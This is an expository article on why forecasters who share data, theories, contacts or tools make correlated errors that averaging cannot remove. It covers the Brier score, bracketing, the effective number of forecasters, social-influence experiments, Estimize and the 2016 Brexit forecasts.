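# Shared Blind Spots in Forecasters Who Draw on the Same Information

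## How averaging forecasts reduces error, and how shared information limits the gain

A shared blind spot is an error that many forecasters make in the same direction because of what they all read, assume or leave out. It limits the accuracy of aggregate forecasts, which combine many forecasts into one, usually by taking the mean or median. Combining forecasts works because people err in different ways, so one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Averaging does not reduce an error that everyone makes, however many people take part. Forecasters who follow the same polls, news and colleagues, or who consult similar AI models, tend to make such errors, and a large crowd of them can provide little more information than one or two people.

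Francis Galton, an English statistician, published the best-known demonstration of averaging in 1907. About 800 visitors to a fair in Plymouth had guessed the weight of an ox. According to WBGO's *No Man Is An Island* (2018), the guesses missed the true weight of 1,198 lb by 37 lb on average, while the median guess missed by only 9 lb. Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds* describes a similar case, in which a finance professor, Jack Treynor, asked a class of 56 to estimate the number of beans in a jar that held 850. The group's estimate was 871, and only one student came closer.

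### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

Many of the forecasts people care about are probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, rather than quantities, such as the weight of an ox. A single outcome can't prove a 70% forecast right or wrong, so grading a forecaster requires a record of many questions. One criterion is calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. But a forecaster can be calibrated by quoting the long-run average every day, which isn't very useful, so researchers usually want a score that also rewards informative forecasts.

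The most common measure of error in probability forecasts is the Brier score, which comes from meteorology. Brier (1950) introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, after meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to grade weather forecasts. In its usual form, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question. Because the difference is squared, confident mistakes raise the score sharply, and a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% gets the lowest expected score by saying 70%.

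### Bracketing

Suppose two people forecast the turnout in an election, and the actual turnout is 60%. Ann forecasts 54% and Ben forecasts 64%. Ann misses by 6 points and Ben by 4, so their average error is 5 points. The average of their forecasts is 59%, which misses by only 1. Now suppose Ann had forecast 70% instead. The errors are then 10 and 4 points, and the average forecast is 67%. It misses by 7 points, the same as the average of the two errors, so averaging the forecasts does no better here than picking one at random would do on average.

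The difference is that 54 and 64 fall on opposite sides of the truth. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* calls this bracketing, and points out that whenever it happens, the averaged estimate must have a smaller error than the judges' average error. This holds for absolute error and for any other convex measure (roughly, one on which each further point of error adds at least as much to the penalty as the last). In the paper's experiments, people commonly believed, mistakenly, that averaging two opinions yields only average accuracy.

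Two forecasters bracket the truth when one guesses too high and the other too low. How often this happens depends on their error correlation, ρ, which measures how closely their errors move together across questions, from −1 to 1. If both make unbiased, normally distributed errors, the chance of bracketing is arccos(ρ)/π. That is one half when the errors are independent, one third at ρ = 0.5, and about 14% at ρ = 0.9. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports researcher Jack Soll's view that people bracket the truth only if they approach the task differently, with different information and training.

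Two probability forecasts of a single event can never bracket its outcome, because the outcome is either 0 or 1 and every forecast lies between. If the forecasts are 0.6 and 0.8 and the event happens, the absolute errors are 0.4 and 0.2, and the average forecast misses by 0.3, which is also the average of the two errors. The two forecasts can still bracket the probability that the available evidence supports. One forecaster may be too confident where another is too timid, and over many questions their average then comes closer to that probability than either forecaster does.

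### What averaging gains on a single question

Under squared error there is an exact accounting of the gain, and it holds for quantities and probabilities alike. Call the forecasts p₁ to pₙ, their average p̄, and the outcome y. Then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error minus the spread of the forecasts. To show this, each forecaster's error can be written as (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y) and squared. When we average over forecasters, the cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero, leaving the spread plus the squared error of the average. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) applies the identity to forecasts by AI models and credits it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby.

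If three forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and it happens, their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.117. The variance of the forecasts around their mean of 0.7 is about 0.027. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 0.09, which is the squared error of the mean forecast.

Since the spread is never negative, the average forecast can't do worse than the typical member of the group on any question, whatever the forecasters have in common. It can easily do worse than the best member, as it does here. More spread improves the average only if individual accuracy doesn't fall by a matching amount. If every forecaster added a random number to their forecast, the spread would grow, but so would the individual errors, and the average would be no better.

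An error that all the forecasters share affects the first term of the identity but not the second. If a shared mistake had lowered all three forecasts by 0.1, their spread would not have changed, and their average would also have been 0.1 lower.

### Correlated errors and the effective number of forecasters

To see what this does to a large crowd, we can look across many questions. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and unbiased: each one's errors average zero over questions and have variance σ². Suppose also that the errors of any two of them correlate at ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

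[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The part with n in it shrinks as the crowd grows. The other part, ρσ², stays put. (When ρ is positive, one can think of each error as a common piece with variance ρσ² and a personal piece with variance (1 − ρ)σ², of which only the personal piece averages out.)

A more intuitive way to express the same thing is the effective number of forecasters, which is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as accurate as that of the actual group. The average of m independent forecasters has variance σ²/m. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for m gives

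m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

When the correlation between forecasters' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging a hundred forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging about two independent ones (100/50.5). Adding more forecasters cannot raise this effective number above two, because its limit is 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 2 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Limit for any crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
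| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The row for 0.1 is perhaps the most surprising. At that correlation, which most people would dismiss as negligible, averaging a hundred forecasts reduces error only about as much as averaging ten independent ones.

The result on dependent experts comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They asked how many independent experts would leave a decision maker with the same remaining uncertainty as a given number of dependent ones, and worked out the answer for normally distributed errors. They described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". Their model also covers negatively correlated errors, which the table omits. If one forecaster tends to be high when another is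 low, the group does better than the same number of independent forecasters, so two forecasters at ρ = −0.5 do as well as four independent ones.

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu describe a related formula from Hogarth (1978). If each expert's forecasts have a correlation of r with the truth and c with each other expert's forecasts, the average of n experts' forecasts correlates with the truth at r√n / √[1 + (n − 1)c]. For ten experts with r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, that correlation is about 0.66. For ten weaker experts with r = 0.5 and c = 0.4, it is about 0.74. So the best expert to add to a panel may well be someone with a poorer record than the current members, if that person makes different errors.

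Using the median instead of the mean doesn't remove the limit. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) explain in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* that if every answer to a question shifts by the same amount, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean (a mean that leaves out the extremes) all shift by that amount too. Removing a common error requires information from outside the set of answers, or different forecasters.

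### When everyone counts the same public signal

In a simple model, forecasters can share an error even when each makes the best possible use of what they know.

Suppose 100 analysts estimate a candidate's share of the vote. They all read the same public poll, and each also has one private source that none of the others has seen, such as a set of conversations in one town. The poll and the private sources are unbiased, their errors are independent, and each has error variance 1, so a typical miss is about one percentage point. An analyst with two equally good sources should report the midpoint, and all of them do.

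Each report then contains half of the poll's error and half of the private source's error, so its error variance is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. Any two reports share the poll's half, so their errors have covariance 1/4 and correlation 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. When we average the 100 reports, the private halves mostly cancel, leaving a variance of 1/400. The poll's half is the same in every report, so it doesn't cancel. The total variance is 0.25 + 0.0025 = 0.2525, which matches the formula in the last section.

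Someone who could see all 101 sources directly, the one poll and the 100 private ones, could average them with equal weight. This pooled estimate would have an error variance of 1/101, or about 0.01, which is about 25 times smaller than that of the average of the reports. The average of the reports typically misses by about 0.5 percentage points, and the pooled estimate by about 0.1.

| Number of analysts | Error variance, average of reports | Error variance, poll counted once |
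|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.2525 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.25025 | 0.0010 |

The average of the reports gives the poll a weight of one half, when its proper weight is 1/101. Each analyst was right to use the poll, but averaging their reports counts it a hundred times. Even averaging only the private sources would give an error variance of 0.01, nearly the lowest possible.

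Between them, the analysts hold enough information for a very good estimate, but averaging their reports loses most of it. Reweighting the reports can't recover it, because every report contains half the poll's error and so does any weighted average of them. Someone who also knows the poll result can do much better. If the poll result is 52 and the reports average 51, the private sources must average 50, because 51 is the midpoint between 50 and 52. Counting the poll once alongside the private sources then gives an estimate of about 50.02, which is below the average of the reports and roughly twice as far from the poll result.

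Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, proved the corresponding result for forecasts of company earnings. They showed that the mean forecast, which investors often use to summarize what analysts know, puts too much weight on the information analysts share relative to what each knows privately. A more precise summary moves the current mean further in the direction it last changed.

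Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, set out a more general version in which the public and private signals may differ in quality. In one of their examples, everyone watches the same m flips of a coin of unknown bias, and each of n people also watches ℓ flips alone. The correct weight on the common flips is m/(m + nℓ), but averaging everyone's best estimates gives them m/(m + ℓ). With ten common flips, ten private flips each and 100 people, the common flips should get about 1% of the weight but get 50%. The model also allows for a shared prior, meaning a belief that everyone holds before seeing any flips. This prior is mathematically equivalent to extra common flips, so averaging overcounts shared assumptions too.

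### Data, theories, contacts and tools

Forecasters can have more in common than a public poll. Broomell and Budescu quote two earlier lists. Morris (1986) named a common body of data, similar academic and professional training, and open discussion of one another's views. Winkler (1981) listed the use of similar aids, such as statistical procedures. We can sort these into data, a theory of how events unfold, social contacts, and tools, and we keep them separate because they call for different remedies.

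Shared data is the case of the 100 analysts. The cure, if there is one, is somebody who has looked at something else.

People who share a theory may look at quite different evidence and still make the same mistake, because they all interpret it the same way. Surowiecki's example is American football, where the economist David Romer analysed about 700 games to work out when a team on its last attempt should try to keep the ball and when it should kick. In the first quarters of those games, Romer found 1,100 plays on which the team would have done better trying to keep the ball, but the teams kicked on 992 of them. Each coach faced a different game, but they all followed the same convention, so a poll of coaches would have reproduced it. More data wouldn't have helped such a group much unless it also came with a reason to doubt the convention.

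Broomell and Budescu offer some evidence on how data and theory compare in their effect on agreement between experts. In their model, every expert sees the same cues (pieces of evidence, such as test results), gives each cue a weight, and adds some random error. Differences in weighting represent differences in theory. Broomell and Budescu found that agreement depends mostly on how closely the cues move together, and rather little on whether the experts weight them alike. When the cues all point the same way, experts tend to reach similar judgments even if they weight the cues differently.

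The model was tested on 16 people who played fantasy baseball and considered themselves experts. They rated unnamed players from statistics alone, so nobody could use private knowledge. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.88 in the group whose statistics overlapped most, where the model had predicted 0.92, and 0.61 in the group whose statistics overlapped least, where it had predicted 0.60. The test was small, with only 16 people in four groups, but the model correctly predicted the order of all four. The model doesn't allow two experts to read the same cue in opposite directions, which is the kind of disagreement that would matter most, and it assumes that no expert has a cue the others lack.

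Social contacts produce shared error when people copy one another. In 1968 the psychologists Stanley Milgram, Leonard Bickman and Lawrence Berkowitz placed people on a street corner to stare up at an empty sky. One starer got a tiny fraction of passers-by to stop, fifteen stopped 45% of them, and a still larger group got more than 80% to look up. Surowiecki uses this to explain social proof, the tendency to assume that if many people do or believe something there must be a good reason for it. Acting on that assumption is often sensible for one person, but it harms the group because someone who copies adds to the count without adding evidence. If 90 of the 100 analysts in the earlier example drop their own reports and all repeat the same colleague's, the error variance of the average rises from 0.2525 to about 0.46, hardly better than the 0.5 of a single analyst, although an observer would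 still see 100 reports.

Shared tools are easy to overlook, since two people who have never met can use the same statistical package, polling model or AI system. Any error the tool makes goes into both forecasts. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured an extreme case, in which the tool produces the entire estimate. They repeatedly asked 15 openly available language models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Errors in two answers by the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across questions, so 30 answers were worth about 1.10 independent ones. For answers by different models, the correlation was 0.591, and 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. These figures come from fairly small models on one type of question, and they don't carry over directly to people who use a model as one input among several.

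### Surowiecki's conditions for a wise crowd

Surowiecki gives four conditions under which a crowd's judgment is likely to be accurate. The first is diversity of opinion, which means that each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of known facts. The second is independence, which means that other people's opinions do not determine one's own. The third is decentralisation, which lets people specialise and draw on local knowledge. The fourth is aggregation, a mechanism that turns private judgments into a collective one. Surowiecki's explanation of why this works is close to the algebra above. Every guess consists of information and error, and the errors of a large and varied group cancel, leaving any information the guesses contained.

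Surowiecki gives two reasons why independence matters. It keeps people's mistakes from lining up, and it makes each person more likely to bring something new. He adds that even biased and irrational people won't make a group dumber so long as they are independent. This is true only if "independent" has its mathematical sense, that people's errors don't move together, and not just the ordinary sense, that they haven't influenced each other. A thousand strangers who read the same misleading article will all lean the same way without ever speaking to each other. Surowiecki does say a few lines earlier that errors are harmless only while they don't point systematically in one direction, and his claim depends on that condition.

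Fortuna and Bertalanič collected their first round of answers from language models before the models communicated. On a fixed question, one answer's deviation from the model's usual answer did not predict the next answer's deviation, so in that sense the answers were fully independent. The answers still had nearly the same error because the model's usual answer was wrong. Forbidding forecasters to confer prevents copying, but it does not stop them from relying on the same data, theories and tools.

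### Why agreement cannot show whether a group is right

Whether close agreement among forecasters justifies more confidence depends on why they agree, which cannot be determined from the forecasts alone.

In the model of the 100 analysts, if the public poll is exactly right, the reports scatter around the truth, with a typical distance of about half a point from their average. If the poll is 3 points too high, every report moves up by 1.5 points but the scatter does not change, so an observer who sees only the reports cannot tell the two situations apart. The usual estimate of an average's precision is the scatter divided by the square root of the number of reports, which here gives 0.5/10 = 0.05 points. This measures only the private part of the error, and the typical error of the average is really 0.5 points, ten times as large.

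Forecasters may agree because they are all accurate, so agreement alone doesn't show that they share a blind spot. If two people's forecasts each correlate at 0.9 with the outcomes and their errors are unrelated, their forecasts will still correlate at about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Broomell and Budescu cite studies in which the correlations between experts ran from 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and they conclude that in many cases consulting many experts isn't worthwhile. But the formula for the effective number requires a correlation between errors, not between forecasts. How much of a 0.85 correlation between forecasts comes from shared error depends on how accurate the experts were.

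Broomell and Budescu address the objection by calculating the lowest agreement between experts that a given level of accuracy permits. In their model, agreement was always at least halfway between that minimum and perfect agreement. Unrelated mistakes would produce agreement exactly halfway (0.81 in the example above), so reaching that level is not evidence of something beyond accuracy. Agreement in the model was well above halfway for most levels of accuracy, which is stronger evidence.

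Agreement can also grow without accuracy improving. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of language models debate their answers for three rounds, the spread of answers within teams fell by 93%, but the error shared by the answers to each question barely changed. Someone who saw only the final answers would have found a near-consensus, but the debate had given them no better reason to believe it.

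Researchers need outcomes, usually many of them, to separate shared knowledge from shared error. A single result shows how far off a group was in forecasting a quantity such as a vote share, but it shows much less about a group's probability for a one-off event. If 100 forecasters all say 30% and the event happens, they may have had a blind spot, or they may have been right about the odds. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only with a long record of comparable questions, and no such record exists for referendums and presidential elections.

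Even a long record does not establish why forecasters share errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič used more than 500 questions with known answers to show that different models erred on the same questions in the same direction. They note that this pattern could come from similar training text, the way the questions were written or mistakes in the answer key. They checked the answer key and found it was not the main source, but they could not decide between the other two. An experimenter who controls what each forecaster sees is better placed to identify the source of a shared error.

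## Experiments with people who share information or see each other's forecasts

To test how people in a group influence each other, researchers usually collect private answers to a question, show some people what others answered, and let everyone revise. A control group revises without seeing others' answers, which separates the effect of seeing them from the effect of thinking again.

### Convergence without much gain in accuracy

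For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich for 12 sessions of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers. On two they saw the group's average after each round, and on the other two they saw everyone's answers from all previous rounds. Pay depended only on a student's own accuracy, so nobody had a financial reason to conform.

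A few enormous guesses made the ordinary mean of the first answers nearly useless. On the question about murders, for example, the mean estimate was 838, but the true number was 198. The researchers therefore averaged the logarithms of the estimates, which gives the geometric mean and reduces the effect of huge guesses. The geometric mean for the murder question was 174.

When students saw other people's answers, the spread within their groups fell sharply, but the error of the group average hardly changed. Neither changed much in the control condition. The researchers also checked where the truth lay among the 12 estimates, using an extension of bracketing to more than two people. Their indicator is 6 when six estimates lie on each side of the truth and 0 when the truth lies outside the group's range. Seeing others' answers lowered the indicator by about one point, yet the students became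 more confident. A decision maker who relied on the group's range or its members' confidence would therefore have been worse off than before.

The word "undermine" in the title fits these last two results better than it fits the accuracy of the average. A group's squared error is the average individual squared error minus the spread, so if the spread falls and the group's error stays the same, individual error must have fallen by as much as the spread. For example, the group's error is 4 when individual error is 10 and the spread is 6, and also when individual error is 5 and the spread is 1. Joshua Becker, a communication researcher, makes this point in the dissertation *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. Becker (2018) cites Farrell (2011), who reanalyzed the Zurich data and found that individual error had decreased, and Gürçay and colleagues (2015), who replicated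 that finding. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports a similar result from an online experiment with groups of six, in which the median individual error in guessing proportions fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after participants saw the others' answers once, and to 9.8 after they saw them a second time.

Lorenz and colleagues mention in a footnote that the group's error did fall slightly, especially when people saw only the average. They attribute this to the skew in the answers. The geometric mean was too low on all six questions and the ordinary mean was too high, so showing people the ordinary mean raised their answers towards the truth. With other questions, it might have moved their answers away from the truth.

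### Who can see whom

In Zurich, everyone who saw other people's answers saw those of the whole group. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, varied whose answers people could see. They recruited 1,360 people online and ran 13 trials, each with two networks of 40 people. In the even network, every person was linked to four others. In the star network, one person, chosen at random, was linked to all 39 others, who were linked to nobody else. The remaining 320 people formed eight control groups. Participants looked at a picture and estimated, for example, the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Those in the networks then saw the average answer of the people they were linked to and revised their own. They did this twice, without knowing which kind of network they were in.

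The researchers measured error in standard deviations of the first answers to each question. In the even networks, the spread fell from 0.96 to 0.55 and the average individual error fell from 0.99 to 0.76. The error of the group mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62, with decreases in 12 of the 13 trials. The control groups' means did not become significantly more accurate.

The mean improves when the more accurate members of a group revise their guesses less than the others do. If everyone moves the same proportion of the way towards the average of the others' guesses, the mean shouldn't change. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 50, 70 and 90. If each moves halfway towards the average of the other two, their new guesses are 65, 70 and 75, and the mean is still 70. But if the person who guessed 90 moves only a tenth of the way, to 87, the mean rises to 74.

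Becker and colleagues found that people with larger initial errors made larger revisions, even after allowing for how far each person had started from their neighbours (a partial correlation of 0.25). The stronger this pattern was on a given question, the more the group's mean improved. If the least accurate people instead revise the least, seeing each other's estimates makes the group's mean worse.

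In the star networks, whether the group mean improved depended mostly on the central person's first answer. The mean's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when that answer was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side. These effects roughly cancelled, so there was no reliable gain or loss over all trials. Choosing the central person by past accuracy wouldn't have helped much, because accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on another (the correlations were about 0.03 to 0.04).

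### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

| | Lorenz and colleagues | Becker and colleagues, even networks |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 12 | 40 |
| Questions | Swiss geography and crime figures | Counts, calories, prices and percentages judged from pictures |
| What people saw | The whole group's average, or all its answers | The average of four neighbours |
| Number of revisions | 4 | 2 |
| Spread | Fell sharply | Fell by 43% |
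| Average individual error | Fell, according to Farrell's reanalysis | Fell by 23% |
| Error of the group's average | Fell slightly, with mixed statistical support | Fell by about a tenth |

The two experiments' results are more alike than the papers' conclusions. In both, people's estimates converged and became individually more accurate, and the group's average changed much less than its spread did. Becker and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to group size. Their simulations of the Zurich design suggest that groups of 12 gave less than a 50% chance of detecting an improvement like the one they found, whereas groups of 40 would have given more than an 80% chance. The simulations assume their own model of how people revise their estimates, but they are a fair reason not to treat the Zurich result as proof that the group's accuracy stayed the same.

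The form of the feedback probably matters less. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) compared groups that saw all the answers with groups that saw only an average, and accuracy improved by similar amounts in both.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a simple mathematical model that reproduces results from an earlier experiment. It concludes that there is no sensible general answer to whether influence helps or harms, because the effect depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the outset. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tested a similar idea on data from four experiments, including the two in the table, with a total of 2,885 participants in 99 groups. Groups did better with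 influence concentrated in a few people when the first estimates had a long tail of very high guesses, and with influence spread evenly when the estimates were closer to a normal distribution.

The advantage of concentrated influence follows from the arithmetic of the mean. Suppose 49 people guess 100 and one guesses 10,000. Their mean is 298. If one member, picked at random, gets a third of the total influence and all 50 share the rest equally, that member almost certainly guessed 100, in which case the group's estimate drops to about 232. The median of the same guesses is 100, so a group that already uses the median has much less to gain from a dominant member.

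This qualifies the simpler lesson that people often take from Becker's experiment. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, still calls centralisation "the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd", but Almaatouq and colleagues found no support for preferring even networks for every task. Extreme tails are less of a problem for forecasts on a bounded scale, such as vote shares or probabilities, so the case for even influence is stronger there, though it still depends on accurate people staying close to their own estimates.

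### How seeing the consensus helps each forecaster and harms the group

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied forecasts on Estimize, a website where people predict companies' quarterly earnings per share. About a third of the users in the study were financial professionals, and many of the others were students or worked in technology. Before forecasting, users could open a page showing the individual forecasts so far and their average (the consensus), and the site recorded who had opened it.

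In 2,147 earnings announcements from 2012 to 2015, users who had looked at the page made smaller errors than those who had not, by about 0.7 cents a share. But when Da and Huang averaged each group's forecasts for each announcement, the average of those who hadn't looked was closer to the actual earnings 59% of the time.

Seeing other people's forecasts can make individual forecasts more accurate but their consensus less accurate. Suppose 20 users each have private information that typically leaves them 1 cent off, with independent errors. If they all forecast without seeing the others' forecasts, the consensus typically misses by 1/√20, or 0.22 cents. Now suppose only four forecast this way, and the other 16 see the average of those four before forecasting. That average has an error variance of 1/4, against 1 for a user's own information, so a sensible user gives it four fifths of the weight.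 Each of the 16 then typically misses by 0.45 cents instead of 1. But the four early forecasts get 84% of the weight in the consensus of all 20, leaving only 16% for the private information of the other 16. The consensus now typically misses by 0.42 cents, nearly twice as much as before.

Estimize users chose whether to look at others' forecasts, and those who looked may have differed from those who didn't. So in 2015 Da and Huang had the site hide the consensus and individual forecasts from randomly selected users on randomly selected stocks. They matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see this information. The blind forecasts were slightly less accurate individually, but their average was more accurate than that of the matched forecasts on 62 of 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this result. A plain sign test gives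 about 0.02, which is much weaker but still decent evidence.

They also compared users' blind forecasts with the same users' revisions. In a pilot with 13 stocks, blind users could revise once they had submitted a forecast and the page had reappeared. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average after revision for ten stocks, less accurate for two and tied for one. Most of the differences were tiny. For Apple, the averages missed by 7.44 and 7.45 cents. The blind average's errors were smaller by a total of about 3.2 cents across the ten stocks, and larger by about the same total across the other two, mainly because of the drug company Gilead. The pilot is better evidence that revision reduces diversity, which fell for 12 of the 13 stocks, than that it makes a consensus much less accurate.

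It may matter that these users had committed to a number first. Becker's participants had done so too, and their groups improved. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes another experiment, by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018), with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Everyone first wrote down private answers to eight factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then discussed four of them in groups of five, for a minute each. Combining the results of a few such discussions gave better answers than averaging the answers of the large crowd. On the ordinary Estimize page, by contrast, users could see the consensus before forming their own view, and early mistakes tended to persist into the final consensus.

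Estimize adopted blind forecasting for everyone in November 2015. For the same stocks, its consensus was more accurate than that of Wall Street analysts 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% afterwards. Other changes may have contributed to the improvement, since this comparison over time was not itself an experiment.

Da and Huang also studied influential users, whom they identified mainly from the site's records of who viewed whom. These users were no more accurate than the rest, but the consensus tended to follow them. They were in a similar position to the central person in Becker's star networks. Da and Huang point out that overconfidence can help here, because a user who puts too much weight on private information at least passes it on to the group.

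### Errors that arise without contact

Becker's data also contain a clear case of people sharing an error without any contact. If 40 people make independent, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 0.96, their mean should typically miss by about 0.15. The first-round means missed by 0.70, before anyone had seen another person's answer. Most of that error must have been common to the group, and about nine tenths of it remained after two rounds of exchange. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people in a crowd that is biased from the start gather more tightly around the wrong value once they learn each other's estimates.

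Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, studied a shared intuition among people betting on American football. The bets used a point spread, which is a handicap on the favourite. If the spread is 7 points, a bet on the favourite wins only if the team wins by more than 7. Over a season, fans wagered more than $20,000 against spreads that the researchers had set to the favourites' disadvantage. The crowd still picked favourites more often than underdogs, even when the bettors knew that the spreads were skewed. The bias grew over the season, even as the fans gained experience. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the way people explained their wins and losses reinforced intuitive choices.

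A plausible explanation is that people find it easy to judge which team is better and use that judgment to answer the harder question of whether it will win by enough. A bettor can make this mistake without any influence from other bettors.

Combining choices can be worse than combining numbers in such a case. Suppose favourites beat the spread in 45% of games, and each bettor independently picks the favourite 60% of the time, without knowing which games those are. A single bettor is right 49% of the time. A majority of 101 bettors picks the favourite in about 98% of games and is right only about 45% of the time. Unlike an average, a majority vote can do worse than its typical member, because a slight shared preference for favourites leads the group to pick them in nearly every game.

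When Simmons and colleagues asked the crowd to estimate the difference in points instead, its predictions were unbiased and more accurate. Changing the question removed an error that isolating the bettors from one another could not have fixed.

### From short tasks to political events

These experiments are well suited to establishing causes because the researchers decide who sees what, know the right answers, and can repeat the test on enough questions to tell a shared error from bad luck. The results show that modest contact is enough to make people's answers converge, and that convergence is weak evidence of accuracy. There is no obvious reason to expect elections to be different.

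The size of the effect on accuracy, and even its direction, are harder to generalize to forecasting. Becker's participants had one minute for each answer and little to go on except their own impression of a picture, while people who forecast an election have months and read the same polls. The accurate participants in Becker's experiment were also the stubborn ones, but this may well vary by topic. Almaatouq and colleagues restrict their conclusions to estimates of non-negative quantities with an objective answer, which excludes probabilities of single events.

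Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left out persuasion, leadership and group pressure, which are all present in politics. They expected herding to be stronger on matters of opinion. They also note that published polls can change parties' popularity, so that a forecast may affect the outcome it predicts.

Estimize is the closest of these settings to political forecasting, since its users predict real events and follow public news. But companies report earnings more often than countries hold elections, so Da and Huang could compare a hundred announcements within months. The users who could not see each other's forecasts also still saw the Wall Street consensus, so the experiment removed only one of their shared signals. Election forecasters who hid their forecasts from one another would still read the same polls, and if they had little private information, hiding their forecasts would not help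 much.

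## The 2016 Brexit referendum

On 23 June 2016, the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union, with 51.9% of the vote going to Leave. The result surprised most people who had published a forecast. The evening before the vote, Fisher and Shorrocks (2016) had averaged all the usable forecasts they knew of, including polls, bookmakers' odds and a survey of experts, in *Final combined EU Referendum forecast*. *Election Forecasting* (Fisher, 2017) explains that relying on polls alone seemed unwise after they had misjudged the 2015 general election.

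### Seven forecasts on the same side of the result

| Method | Remain's share (%) | Miss (points) | Chance that Remain wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion polls | 50.6 | 2.5 | 55.6 |
| Citizen forecasts | 52.0 | 3.9 | 55.2 |
| Models based on polls | 52.5 | 4.4 | 68.5 |
| Betting markets | 53.5 | 5.4 | 76.7 |
| Volunteer forecasts | 54.0 | 5.9 | 74.0 |
| Expert forecasts | 55.1 | 7.0 | 62.0 |
| Models not based on polls | 55.6 | 7.5 | – |
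| Prediction markets | – | – | 73.4 |
| Mean | 53.3 | 5.2 | 66.5 |
| Result | 48.1 | – | Leave won |

Citizen forecasts come from surveys that ask voters who they think will win. The volunteers had entered a sweepstake at *The Times* or made forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Betting market forecasts come from the odds at traditional bookmakers. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability.

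All seven methods overestimated Remain's vote share, so no two forecasts bracketed the result. The forecasts missed by 5.2 points on average, and their mean missed by the same amount, so averaging did not reduce the absolute error. It did reduce the squared error slightly, from an average of 30.0 for the seven forecasts to 27.3 for their mean. The difference of 2.7 is the variance of the forecasts.

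If the seven errors had been independent and equally likely to fall on either side, all seven would have fallen on the same side about one time in 64. But the methods overlapped. The poll-based models took the polls as input, bettors could read the polls, and the *Times* sweepstake supplied forecasts to both the expert and volunteer categories. The same pattern had appeared on 26 April, when Fisher and Shorrocks collected six forecasts of the vote share, which ranged from 52.0% to 56.2% for Remain.

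Bad polls can explain only part of the miss. The polls came closer to the result than any of the other six methods, so whatever forecasters knew or assumed beyond the polls moved them in the wrong direction. The models that didn't use current polls had the largest errors. One of them used economic growth, inflation and the government's time in office. Others started from the parties' vote shares in earlier elections and estimated how many of each party's supporters would choose Remain.

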